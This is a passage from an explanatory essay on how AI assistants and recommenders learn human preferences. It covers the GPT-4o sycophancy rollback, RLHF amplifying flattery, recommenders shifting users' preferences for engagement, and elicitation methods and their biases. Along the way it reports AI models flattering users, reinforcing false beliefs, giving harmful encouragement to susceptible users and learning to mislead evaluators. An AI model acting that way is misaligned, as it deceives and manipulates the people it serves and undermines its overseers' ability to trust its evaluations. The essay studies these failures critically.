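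The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI established that the new model was more sycophantic, that the update had added the ratings signal, and that its tests had missed the problem. It was less sure of the cause. The update had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make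 sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI's earlier and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is more definite, saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. The incident is therefore much better evidence that approval is a poor test for sycophancy than that training on approval caused it.

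*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests how training on human preferences could make a model more sycophantic. People comparing two answers tend to favour the one that agrees with them, a reward model trained on the comparisons learns this bias, and training a language model against the reward model makes the bias stronger. The paper proposes a change to training that stops agreement from increasing and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce.

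### Which preferences should count

Few people would defend flattery, but a system that changes what people want is harder to judge because they may be happy with the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob would rate a day of conspiracy videos at −100 and a day without them at zero. After one day of watching, he is a believer and rates each further day of videos at +100.

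If each day is scored by Bob's preferences on that day, the recommender can earn 300 points over five days by converting him. The same five days score −500 by his original preferences and +500 by his final ones. No one can tell from the numbers alone which total to use. They could be identical for piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, and most parents would pay for those lessons.

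Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a serious weakness in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What this permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob, if the system plans at least three days ahead | It rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob, even within a single day | It ignores every earlier objection |
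| The person at the start | Leaving Bob alone, but keeping an existing believer supplied with conspiracies | It prevents people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Whatever those uninfluenced selves would favour | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Pleasing people without changing them | It may permit almost nothing |
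| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, if it works today | It ignores later harm |
| One privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would hold after careful reflection | Whatever those preferences favour | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every self the person could become | Only what all of them like at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Relying on earlier preferences can give a system a reason to change them, even though it appears to remove any such reason. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

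Later preferences draw on more experience. If a driver comes to like the back streets after using them for a month, there is good reason to trust the new preference because the driver has now tried both routes. This reason does not apply to changes caused by deception, which leaves people knowing less. A system judged by people's later preferences can also influence its own evaluation by changing those preferences.

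A third answer is to count the preferences a person would endorse. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences about what one wants from preferences about how one comes to want it. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. A driver may be happy to come to like quiet roads by trying them, but object to an app that creates the same liking with false reports of accidents. On this view, the process matters as well as the result, which helps explain why most people accept the piano lessons and reject Bob's conversion.

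A system that changes someone's preferences could also make them endorse the new ones, just as Bob endorses his new beliefs once he is converted. Philosophers often try to avoid this problem by asking what someone would want if they were calm, informed and unhurried. Franklin and colleagues reply that some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, so the choice of ideal conditions depends on the person. They add that a weak wish to have different preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

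For a route planner, the most defensible rule is to let drivers decide in advance which kinds of influence they accept, and to forbid covert influence regardless of what they later come to like. Drivers must be able to change their decision, or they would be bound by choices they no longer agree with. The assistant might still influence that change, but an open suggestion that the driver can refuse is much easier to check than a gradual change of taste. The rule also permits harmless changes. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS have not lost power over their lives.

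Some designers try to avoid the question by limiting how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues found that this only partly works. A short horizon rules out manipulation that takes many steps, and makes other kinds less worthwhile because the system has little time to benefit from them. But it also leaves delayed harms out of the system's planning. For example, clickbait gets clicks at first but erodes users' trust over time, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

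### Comparing people with an uninfluenced group

No single target is safe, so a designer has to check how the system is affecting people. The most direct way is to compare their preferences with what they would have been without the system.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this in a simulation. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people towards those tastes. As a baseline, the team used the preferences that people developed when a recommender showed them random items. They then scored each recommender's choices by three sets of preferences:

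| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Their baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with all three scores in its target | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender in the second row scores highest on current satisfaction, but its scores in the other two columns show that it moved people's preferences far from where they would otherwise have been. Including those two scores in its target largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

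A real company cannot observe its users' preferences directly. When the team estimated them from simulated behaviour, the two negative scores in the second row became 1.28 and 2.05. The estimates still ranked that recommender below the one with the broader target, but they did not show that its choices had become worthless by the users' original standards.

For the route assistant, a designer could give a random group of drivers the same maps without personal suggestions, and after six months ask all the drivers to choose between the same pairs of roads. The test needs many drivers. If 44% of 1,000 drivers with suggestions choose the main road, compared with 40% of 1,000 without suggestions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 percentage points, so the test could miss a real shift of that size.

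The baseline always influences people too. Random videos change them, and so does the chronological feed that researchers have compared with Twitter's ranked feed. A difference between the groups isn't necessarily harmful, since the assisted drivers may have discovered a pleasant road. The check can show that the assistant has changed people, but finding out how requires further investigation.

### Measuring delayed regret

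Another check is to ask people for their rating after they have seen the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this for chatbots that give advice. A customer who rates a shopping assistant on the spot has to predict how well the product will meet their needs, and the assistant can raise its rating by making the product sound better. In *RLHS*, the customer, or a language model standing in for one, rates the assistant after a simulation shows whether the product met their needs. The route assistant could ask for a rating the next day and show how long the other road would have taken, which would remove the benefit of overstating journey times.

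Regret is much less useful for detecting changed beliefs, because the more completely a system changes someone's mind, the less regret they will feel. Sharma and colleagues found that some people regretted sending partners or relatives messages written by Claude, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged still held those beliefs.

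Waiting longer before measuring regret may help, but it is hard to know how long to wait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects of manipulative messages were still present a week later. During the wait, the people with the most to regret may stop using the service. Others will regret good advice because of bad luck, such as a crash that blocked the recommended road. And if a designer trains the system to minimise regret, the training rewards it for persuading people that they have nothing to regret.

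### Examining susceptible groups separately

In the arithmetic above, targeting 2% of users raised overall approval by one percentage point, so the harm would not show up in the average. Approval among the susceptible users alone would be more misleading, because it rises from 40% to 90%. To find the harm, a designer has to examine what the system tells those users.

A designer can test whether a system treats some people differently without recruiting real users. The designer writes pairs of requests that differ only in a detail about the person, and compares the answers. Williams and colleagues did this with two versions of one simulated user, and their trained model gave sound advice to one and harmful encouragement to the other. For the route assistant, the pairs might differ in whether the driver is anxious, new to the city or late for work.

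The weakness is that the designer must guess which details matter. Williams and colleagues think that standard tests missed the problem because the questions did not resemble the conversations used in training. People's susceptibility to manipulation also varies with the situation. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, people's responses depended on how a message was framed, and appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Someone who is usually hard to manipulate may be easy to manipulate in a panic, so sorting people into fixed groups will miss some of the danger.

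Real conversations are a better guide to which details matter, but few of them involve vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about ten. To find those ten, a company has to search for evidence of crisis or illness, which is intrusive. If it stores the results, it creates the record of people's weaknesses that Gorman and Armstrong warn against, and it must keep that record away from any system trained for engagement.

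### Keeping feedback out of the training target

A designer can remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences by using their reactions only to monitor the system, not to train it. Reactions work well for monitoring. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues' reward model predicted changes in the rate of heart reactions with a correlation of 0.95. A sudden rise in hearts with no matching rise in helpfulness would be a warning.

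Not training on the ratings loses useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a model that never learns from complaints will repeat its mistakes. Another training target must also replace the ratings, and models may learn to game it too. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' judgements taught models to mislead the evaluators about facts and code. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually, though, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

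User ratings can also influence a system's behaviour when a company uses them to choose which version to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions without using ratings, then releases the one with the most thumbs-up. If quality and flattery vary independently and affect the ratings equally, the released version will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in both. This effect is weaker than that of training directly on the ratings, but it grows with every round of selection. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it released the GPT-4o update on the basis of users' approval in the A/B test. The company has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when such tests look good.

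## Asking people what they want

Most of the evidence so far comes from what people do while using a system. Asking them directly is often quicker and less intrusive, but people sometimes misjudge themselves, and their answers depend on how the designer asks.

### Five ways of asking

| Method | Example | What it measures | Cost to the driver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good was this route, from one to five? | How much the driver liked one option | A tap | People use the scale differently |
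| Paired comparison | Which of these two routes do you prefer? | The order of two options | Studying both | The answer hides how strong the preference is |
| Trade-off questions | Would you drive five minutes longer to avoid 12 minutes of traffic? | How much of one thing the driver would give up for another | A series of careful choices | They cover only the features the designer thought of |
| Open interview | What makes a journey pleasant for you? | Reasons and concerns in the driver's own words | Often half an hour or more | General answers may not settle particular choices |
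| Judging hypothetical behaviour | Your child is ill in the back. Should the assistant take this road? | Wishes about situations that have not arisen | Imagining the situation | The driver may imagine it wrongly |

Four stars from a generous driver may mean the same as three from a strict one. Asking drivers to compare two routes avoids this problem because each driver applies one standard to both, but a driver who slightly prefers the back streets gives the same answer as one who cannot bear the main road.

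Market researchers call a set of trade-off questions *conjoint analysis*. They usually show people a series of products that differ in several features at once, and estimate from the choices how much each feature matters. Two questions can narrow down the driver's w, the extra minutes they would accept per minute of traffic avoided. If they would drive four minutes longer to avoid 12 minutes of traffic, but not six minutes longer, w lies between 0.33 and 0.5. The two roads to work tie at about 0.42, so the assistant needs a third question. Some versions choose each question based on earlier answers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* that even these versions estimate a utility function that the researchers specified in advance. If the designer forgot to include bridges, asking more trade-off questions won't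 reveal that a driver is afraid of them.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated trade-offs from people's choices between chatbot responses. A user choosing between responses with accuracy scores of 7 and 3 out of 10 picked the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. But 16% of users gave the accuracy score no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% would make the same choices whether they didn't care about accuracy or couldn't spot errors.

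Hypothetical questions are the only practical way to learn what people want in situations that are rare or dangerous. In an advance directive, for example, a patient states which treatments they would refuse. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) presents an algorithm that generates hypothetical sequences of behaviour for a person to judge. One setting controls how far the algorithm favours realism over informativeness. With no weight on realism, it can produce scenes that people cannot understand and that would never occur, but too much weight keeps it from ever reaching the unusual cases that hypothetical questions are useful for.

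The format of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. *ProCompNav* (2026) tested questions that a robot might ask when it is unsure which object a person wants. Twenty people took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open one, and all of them preferred yes-or-no questions. In a second test, 14 of 20 people preferred to get questions in one batch rather than at intervals. A route planner could therefore ask the driver three questions when it is installed and no more after that.

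### Choosing the next question

Every question uses up some of the driver's patience, so the assistant should ask the one likely to teach it most. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends the question with the largest *expected information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if w were known)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the probability of a "yes" is p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The first H term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the driver will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the driver's preference, because people answer hard questions erratically.

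Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to w = 0.25 and w = 0.5, and assumes β = 1. Driving x minutes longer to avoid m minutes of traffic is worth w × m − x to the driver. The softmax model converts this value into the probability that the driver says yes.

| Question | "Yes" if w = 0.25 | "Yes" if w = 0.5 | First term | Second term | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes longer to avoid 16 of traffic? | 12% | 88% | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
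| 45 seconds longer to avoid 2 minutes of traffic? | 44% | 56% | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 12 minutes longer to avoid 16 of traffic? | 0.03% | 1.8% | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.008 |

The top question splits the hypotheses evenly, and drivers of either type find it fairly easy to answer. A "yes" raises the probability that w is 0.5 from 50% to 88%, and a "no" lowers it to 12%. The bottom question is nearly useless because almost everyone would refuse, and the expected "no" lowers the probability only to 49.6%.

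An even split is not enough, as the middle question shows. The assistant cannot predict the answer, but only because the driver can hardly tell the two options apart. An older method called volume removal chooses questions whose answers are equally likely, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that this method could show people two almost indistinguishable robot movements. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. The system learned faster from the questions chosen by information gain.

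The rule has two limitations for a route planner. It covers only the hypotheses on the designer's list, and it scores questions by the bits of information they provide rather than the minutes they could save the driver. A question that separates w = 0.1 from w = 0.3 may be highly informative even though the assistant should suggest the main road in both cases. Before asking a question, the designer should check that some possible answer would change the route.

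### Errors in what people say

**Hypothetical bias.** People often say they would pay more for something than they pay when the money is real. In 2005, Murphy and colleagues combined 28 valuation studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. If the same ratio held for time, a driver who said they would accept six extra minutes for the back streets would actually accept about 4.4. The back streets take five minutes longer, so the correction would reverse the suggestion. A ratio for money would need testing before it was applied to minutes, but the example shows that even a small exaggeration can matter. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose between options, which is a reason to show the driver two routes instead of asking for a number.

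**Social desirability.** People also give answers that make them look good. In 1993, Hadaway, Marler and Chaves compared American polls with head counts in churches and concluded that weekly attendance was about half what people reported. A driver might claim to avoid residential streets out of concern for the people who live there. That claim is harder to check than church attendance, because researchers can't observe the driver's preferences directly.

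**Wording.** In an American survey that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether the country should forbid them, only 46% said yes, although the two policies are the same. A designer can detect such effects by giving two random halves of the drivers different wordings, such as "avoid traffic" and "take a longer route".

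**Misreporting.** Drivers have little reason to lie when asked about their own routes, but they have more reason when a company pools the answers to choose one policy for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard way of learning from many people's comparisons ranks options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count* and have long known that people can manipulate it.

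Suppose 55 of 100 drivers like the main road best, then the back streets, then a toll motorway. The other 45 put the back streets first and the main road second. If those 45 falsely claim to prefer the motorway to the main road, they get their way:

| Route | Average share won, honest answers | Average share won after 45 drivers lie |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 77.5% | 55% |
| Back streets | 72.5% | 72.5% |
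| Motorway | 0% | 22.5% |

A different rule for combining answers can sometimes remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Aggregation* describes one for questions where each person has an ideal point on a scale and likes options less the further they are from it. If every driver names a value of w and the company uses the median, a driver whose ideal is above the median gains nothing by naming a higher figure. If the company used the average, a higher figure could move the result closer to that driver's ideal.

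Pooled comparisons also lose information even when everyone answers honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students, so training on the pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose a mention makes the advice one point worse for each of 80 richer students and ten points better for each of 20 poorer ones. Including it adds 120 points overall, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. Ratings could record how strongly people feel, but they would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

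### What young adults say and what they click

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan sites. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but their reactions in the mock feed showed no such preference.

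The team interviewed 20 participants for about an hour each. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, they asked each participant to design a feed for a fictional person. Participants decided which values should guide the feed, then arranged or discarded 15 posts. They mentioned balance and accuracy most often, and only five mentioned entertainment. The feeds they built resembled a popularity ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

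When participants explained the gap, they mostly blamed the platforms. They thought provocative posts attract reactions even from people who do not want to see more of them, and that companies promote such posts because engagement brings in money. They also suspected the most opinionated users react most often and so have too much influence on what everyone sees. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown a great many more. Four participants built feeds much like those an engagement algorithm would produce. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a social media company would, and two wanted a trustworthy feed but could not tell which sources were reliable.

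The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the team interviewed only people who had one. The team also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who reacted to a low-quality post and then gave that kind of content one coin or none. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 per post, so someone who spread the coins almost evenly and liked one partisan post could count as contradicting themselves. Participants' explanations are also incomplete. They blamed ranking algorithms, but they also reacted to low-quality posts in the mock feed, which the researchers had selected by hand.

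### Whether clicks or considered answers should count

Those who trust clicks argue that choices, unlike answers, have consequences. On this view, someone who asks for serious news but opens gossip every evening wants gossip, and a system that withholds it serves the person's self-image. Those who trust considered answers reply that people click quickly and often out of habit. *Aggregation* cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they tired, though their medical values presumably did not. Kim and colleagues also favour considered answers. They argue that a task which gives people time to reflect comes closer to their real preferences, but concede that those may be impossible to establish.

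The best recent evidence for choices comes from Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. Real money depended on both. Given a person's 13 choices, the model predicted 74% of their choices in new pairs. Given the written instructions, it predicted 71%, and with no information about the person, 65%. Two choices from suitably difficult pairs were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

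This result is weaker evidence for relying on choices than it seems. Ellis and Huang measured success by what people chose later, so they assumed that choices were the right standard, just as Kim and colleagues assumed that reflection was the better guide. Much of the gap also came from poor writing. When a model wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so words could convey most of the information if people knew what to write. Lotteries also involve little of the temptation that makes people doubt their own clicks.

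People also don't know which method suits them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one method, 56% of those who did better with one method picked the better one, a rate Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing.

This experiment got its "revealed preferences" from answers to questions with real stakes, without recording anyone's daily life. That is its most useful feature for someone worried about monitoring. A route planner could do the same by offering the driver two routes before a real trip and using whichever one they pick.

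When what people say they want conflicts with what they do, which is the better guide depends on the decision. A driver who says they like quiet roads but takes the main road whenever both are open and familiar probably overestimates how much they like quiet. A reader who clicks on gossip but would switch it off for the coming month has also made a choice, with time to think. A designer can test which case applies by letting people commit in advance and seeing whether they keep the setting. Companies can also use a few survey answers to correct what they infer from clicks.

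### Language models as interviewers

Unlike a printed questionnaire, a language model can ask follow-up questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, using GPT-4. They gave 388 people up to five minutes to convey their preferences about which articles to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. Some people wrote a paragraph or labelled examples, while others answered the model's questions. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

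The model's questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Its yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, though the advantage was not statistically significant for the loaf of bread. People generally found that answering questions took no more mental effort than writing, and often less. Written rules could mislead the model because people did not always believe what they wrote. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

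Since then, researchers have trained models to ask better questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) reports improvements, but its users were simulated by language models, and the paper warns that real people may behave differently. When *ProCompNav* tested open questions, 89% of real people's answers in Korean were three words or fewer, while simulated users wrote at length. Tests on simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a system can learn from open questions.

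Comparisons with fixed questions have been less favourable than Li and colleagues' comparison with written paragraphs. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned homeowners to a spoken interview led by an AI model or to fixed questions on the same topics, and paid professional moderators to interview a third group. Each method cost about $5,000 at market prices:

| | AI-led interview | Fixed questions | Human interviewer |
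|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Time each participant spoke | 8.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| Distinct customer needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |

Participants enjoyed the AI-led interview about as much as the fixed questions, though they sounded more engaged with a human. The team then used a model to predict how each person would rate advertisements they had not discussed. Participants had talked for almost twice as long in the AI-led interviews as with the fixed questions, but the predictions were about equally accurate, at 74.3% and 74.2%. Predictions from demographic information alone were about 73% accurate.

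Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found even less benefit for moral choices. An AI model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, and each then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas. Given the full interview, another model predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 40.7% for assuming that each person would give the most common answer. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both kinds. The interviews did help the model guess participants' personality types, raising its accuracy from 33% to 54%. But in 85% of the wrong predictions, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. With 46 participants, the study could have missed an improvement of about three percentage points.

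The interviews seem to have failed because people talked about themselves in general, while the predictions were about particular decisions. A driver can talk about loving the countryside without revealing whether they would give up five minutes for it. Deng and colleagues found that adding a person's response to one similar advertisement improved the predicted ratings, and Ellis and Huang needed only two relevant choices. A sensible designer would therefore interview a few dozen drivers to find out what matters to them, such as tolls, bridges or school gates, and then ask every driver two or three trade-off questions about those things.

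### Agreed standards in place of individual preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding a person's preferences, the aim of every method so far, is the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values, social norms and reasons, so a preference can change with the context and may be unjust or the result of pressure. The paper proposes that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. Preferences would still be evidence about which standards are good, but satisfying preferences would no longer define success.

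Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that common training methods already work this way in part. When companies pay people to compare chatbot answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the annotator personally likes. For a general assistant, they suggest standards such as admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others.

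For the route planner, the agreed standards might be these:

- Obey traffic law.
- Give honest journey times.
- Keep through traffic away from schools at opening time.
- Show both routes when they are nearly equal.

The second rule would forbid the assistant from overstating journey times to earn better ratings. None of these rules requires a record of anybody's trips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that following a limited set of rules takes less information than inferring many preferences. Enforcing the rules need not involve watching real drivers either, because an inspector could test the assistant with invented ones.

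Role-based standards limit how an assistant may learn and use w, but they do not determine which road this driver should take, so the assistant still has to learn w. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, and they list travel planning among the narrow tasks where a reward function can be appropriate.

People may also fail to agree. Drivers want the back streets open as a short cut, and residents want them quiet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few principles is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, and that people can run separate systems when their choices hardly affect others. The second point does not apply to the back streets, where every car disturbs the residents. For disputes like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules that people *would* accept if they negotiated. That makes negotiation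 less work, but somebody must then predict what the residents would accept, either by inferring it from their behaviour or by asking them.

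## Correcting behavioural data with a few direct answers

A driver might take 400 trips a year and answer three questions about them. Three answers are too few to plan every trip, but they can help a designer interpret the trips. This approach treats following a suggested route as evidence of a hidden quantity, the suggestion's *value* to the driver, rather than as a preference in itself. A small amount of explicit feedback determines what "value" means.

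### The anchor-variable model

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) developed a version of this approach for Twitter. It needs one piece of feedback, called the *anchor*, whose connection with value the designer is willing to assume. They used the "See less often" button on notifications as the anchor, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

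Suppose the route assistant has a similar button, and drivers pressed it for 200 of 10,000 suggestions. The designer assumes that drivers valued half of the suggestions. All 200 presses must then have come from the 5,000 suggestions they did not value, so drivers press the button for 4% of those. If that rate is the same whatever else the driver did, dividing the presses in any part of the log by 4% gives the number of unvalued suggestions there:

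| What the driver did | Suggestions | Presses | Unvalued suggestions (presses ÷ 4%) | Share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the route | 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 90% |
| Followed it without saving it | 5,000 | 76 | 1,900 | 62% |
| Left it partway | 4,000 | 120 | 3,000 | 25% |

The same calculation as a formula is

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(not valued) × P(press | behaviour) ÷ P(press)

Drivers pressed the button for only 2% of suggestions, but those presses make it possible to interpret what drivers did with the other 98%. Most platforms instead choose by hand how many points a click or a share is worth.

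If drivers valued 80% of the suggestions, rather than half as assumed, the last column would read 96%, 85% and 70%. The order is the same, so the assistant would favour the same suggestions. However, the designer can't quote 62% as the share of drivers who were happy with a route they followed, because that figure depends on the assumption.

### What the model assumes

Milli and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the press rate may depend on what else the person did. For each pattern of behaviour b, the log shows how often b occurs with a press and without one. The designer wants to know how often b occurs with a valued suggestion and with an unvalued one:

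P(b, press) = P(b, valued) × P(press | b, valued) + P(b, not valued) × P(press | b, not valued)

P(b, no press) = P(b, valued) × P(no press | b, valued) + P(b, not valued) × P(no press | b, not valued)

If the designer knows the press rates, these are two equations with two unknowns. The first assumption is that people press at different rates for valued and unvalued suggestions, which ensures a single solution. Working out the press rates requires two more assumptions. Pressing the button must not affect any other behaviour in the log, which is reasonable if it is usually the last thing a person does. And once we know that someone pressed the button, what they did beforehand must give no further information about whether they valued the suggestion.

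The designer also has to specify which behaviours depend on which, and a mistake here can ruin the results. Suppose the button appears mainly on a trip summary. Drivers open the summary for 4,000 of the 10,000 suggestions and make 160 of their 200 presses there. Because 160 divided by 4% is 4,000, the simple formula implies that drivers valued none of those 4,000 suggestions. But drivers who open the summary press more often partly because they can see the button.

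The designer can correct this by using separate press rates for opened and unopened summaries, but must first know how often drivers open the summary after valued and unvalued suggestions. Milli and colleagues estimate such figures by comparing recommendations picked at random, which they assume had no value, with recommendations picked by the usual algorithm, half of which they assume had value. If drivers open 20% of summaries after random suggestions and 40% after ordinary ones, then under these assumptions they open 60% after valued ones. Valued suggestions then account for 3,000 of the 4,000 opened summaries, or 75% instead of none. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this step is rough. If drivers valued a fifth of the random suggestions, the share would be 92% instead of 75%.

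The same problem arose on Twitter, where the team fitted the model to three days of notifications. The simple formula put the "probability" that a clicked notification was valuable at −1.19. This implies that people who clicked pressed "See less often" about 4.4 times as often as average, probably because they had to read a tweet before deciding against it. Once the model allowed for this, the probability was 0.65 for a click, 0.77 for watching a video, 0.93 for a reply and 0.96 for a retweet. When people spent a long time in the app, the probability was 0.91 if they had entered it through the notification and 0.64 if they were already there.

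These results look sensible, but that is weak evidence for the model, because the team had revised it after an earlier version gave implausible results. The team did not compare the results with what users said they valued.

### When the anchor is biased

A longer log does not correct a biased anchor. Suppose drivers dislike half of 5,000 back-street suggestions and half of 5,000 main-road suggestions. They press the button for 6% of the back-street suggestions they dislike, perhaps because getting lost is annoying, but for only 2% of the main-road suggestions they dislike. The log then shows 150 presses for back streets and 50 for main roads. If the designer divides both counts by the average rate of 4%, they would conclude that drivers dislike 75% of the back-street suggestions and 25% of the main-road ones, when drivers actually dislike half of each.

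Milli and colleagues warn against using Twitter's "Favorite" button as an anchor, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users used complaint buttons, and people often reported or blocked posts to influence what others saw.

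Asking randomly chosen people a question avoids part of this problem, because the designer decides whom to ask. It also makes the algebra unnecessary. If 1,000 drivers say whether they valued a suggestion, the designer can fit an ordinary model that predicts the answer from their behaviour, and then apply it to everyone else. The answers still contain the usual survey errors, and some people will not reply.

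### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Direct questions can also show how far a system that learns from behaviour has moved away from what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; journal version 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

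| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be more partisan than one from the chronological feed about 57% of the time, but users would want it more only 52% of the time. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. A company that looked only at usage would conclude that the algorithm served its users very well.

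The team then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted out of the 20 or so they had rated and breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But the fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

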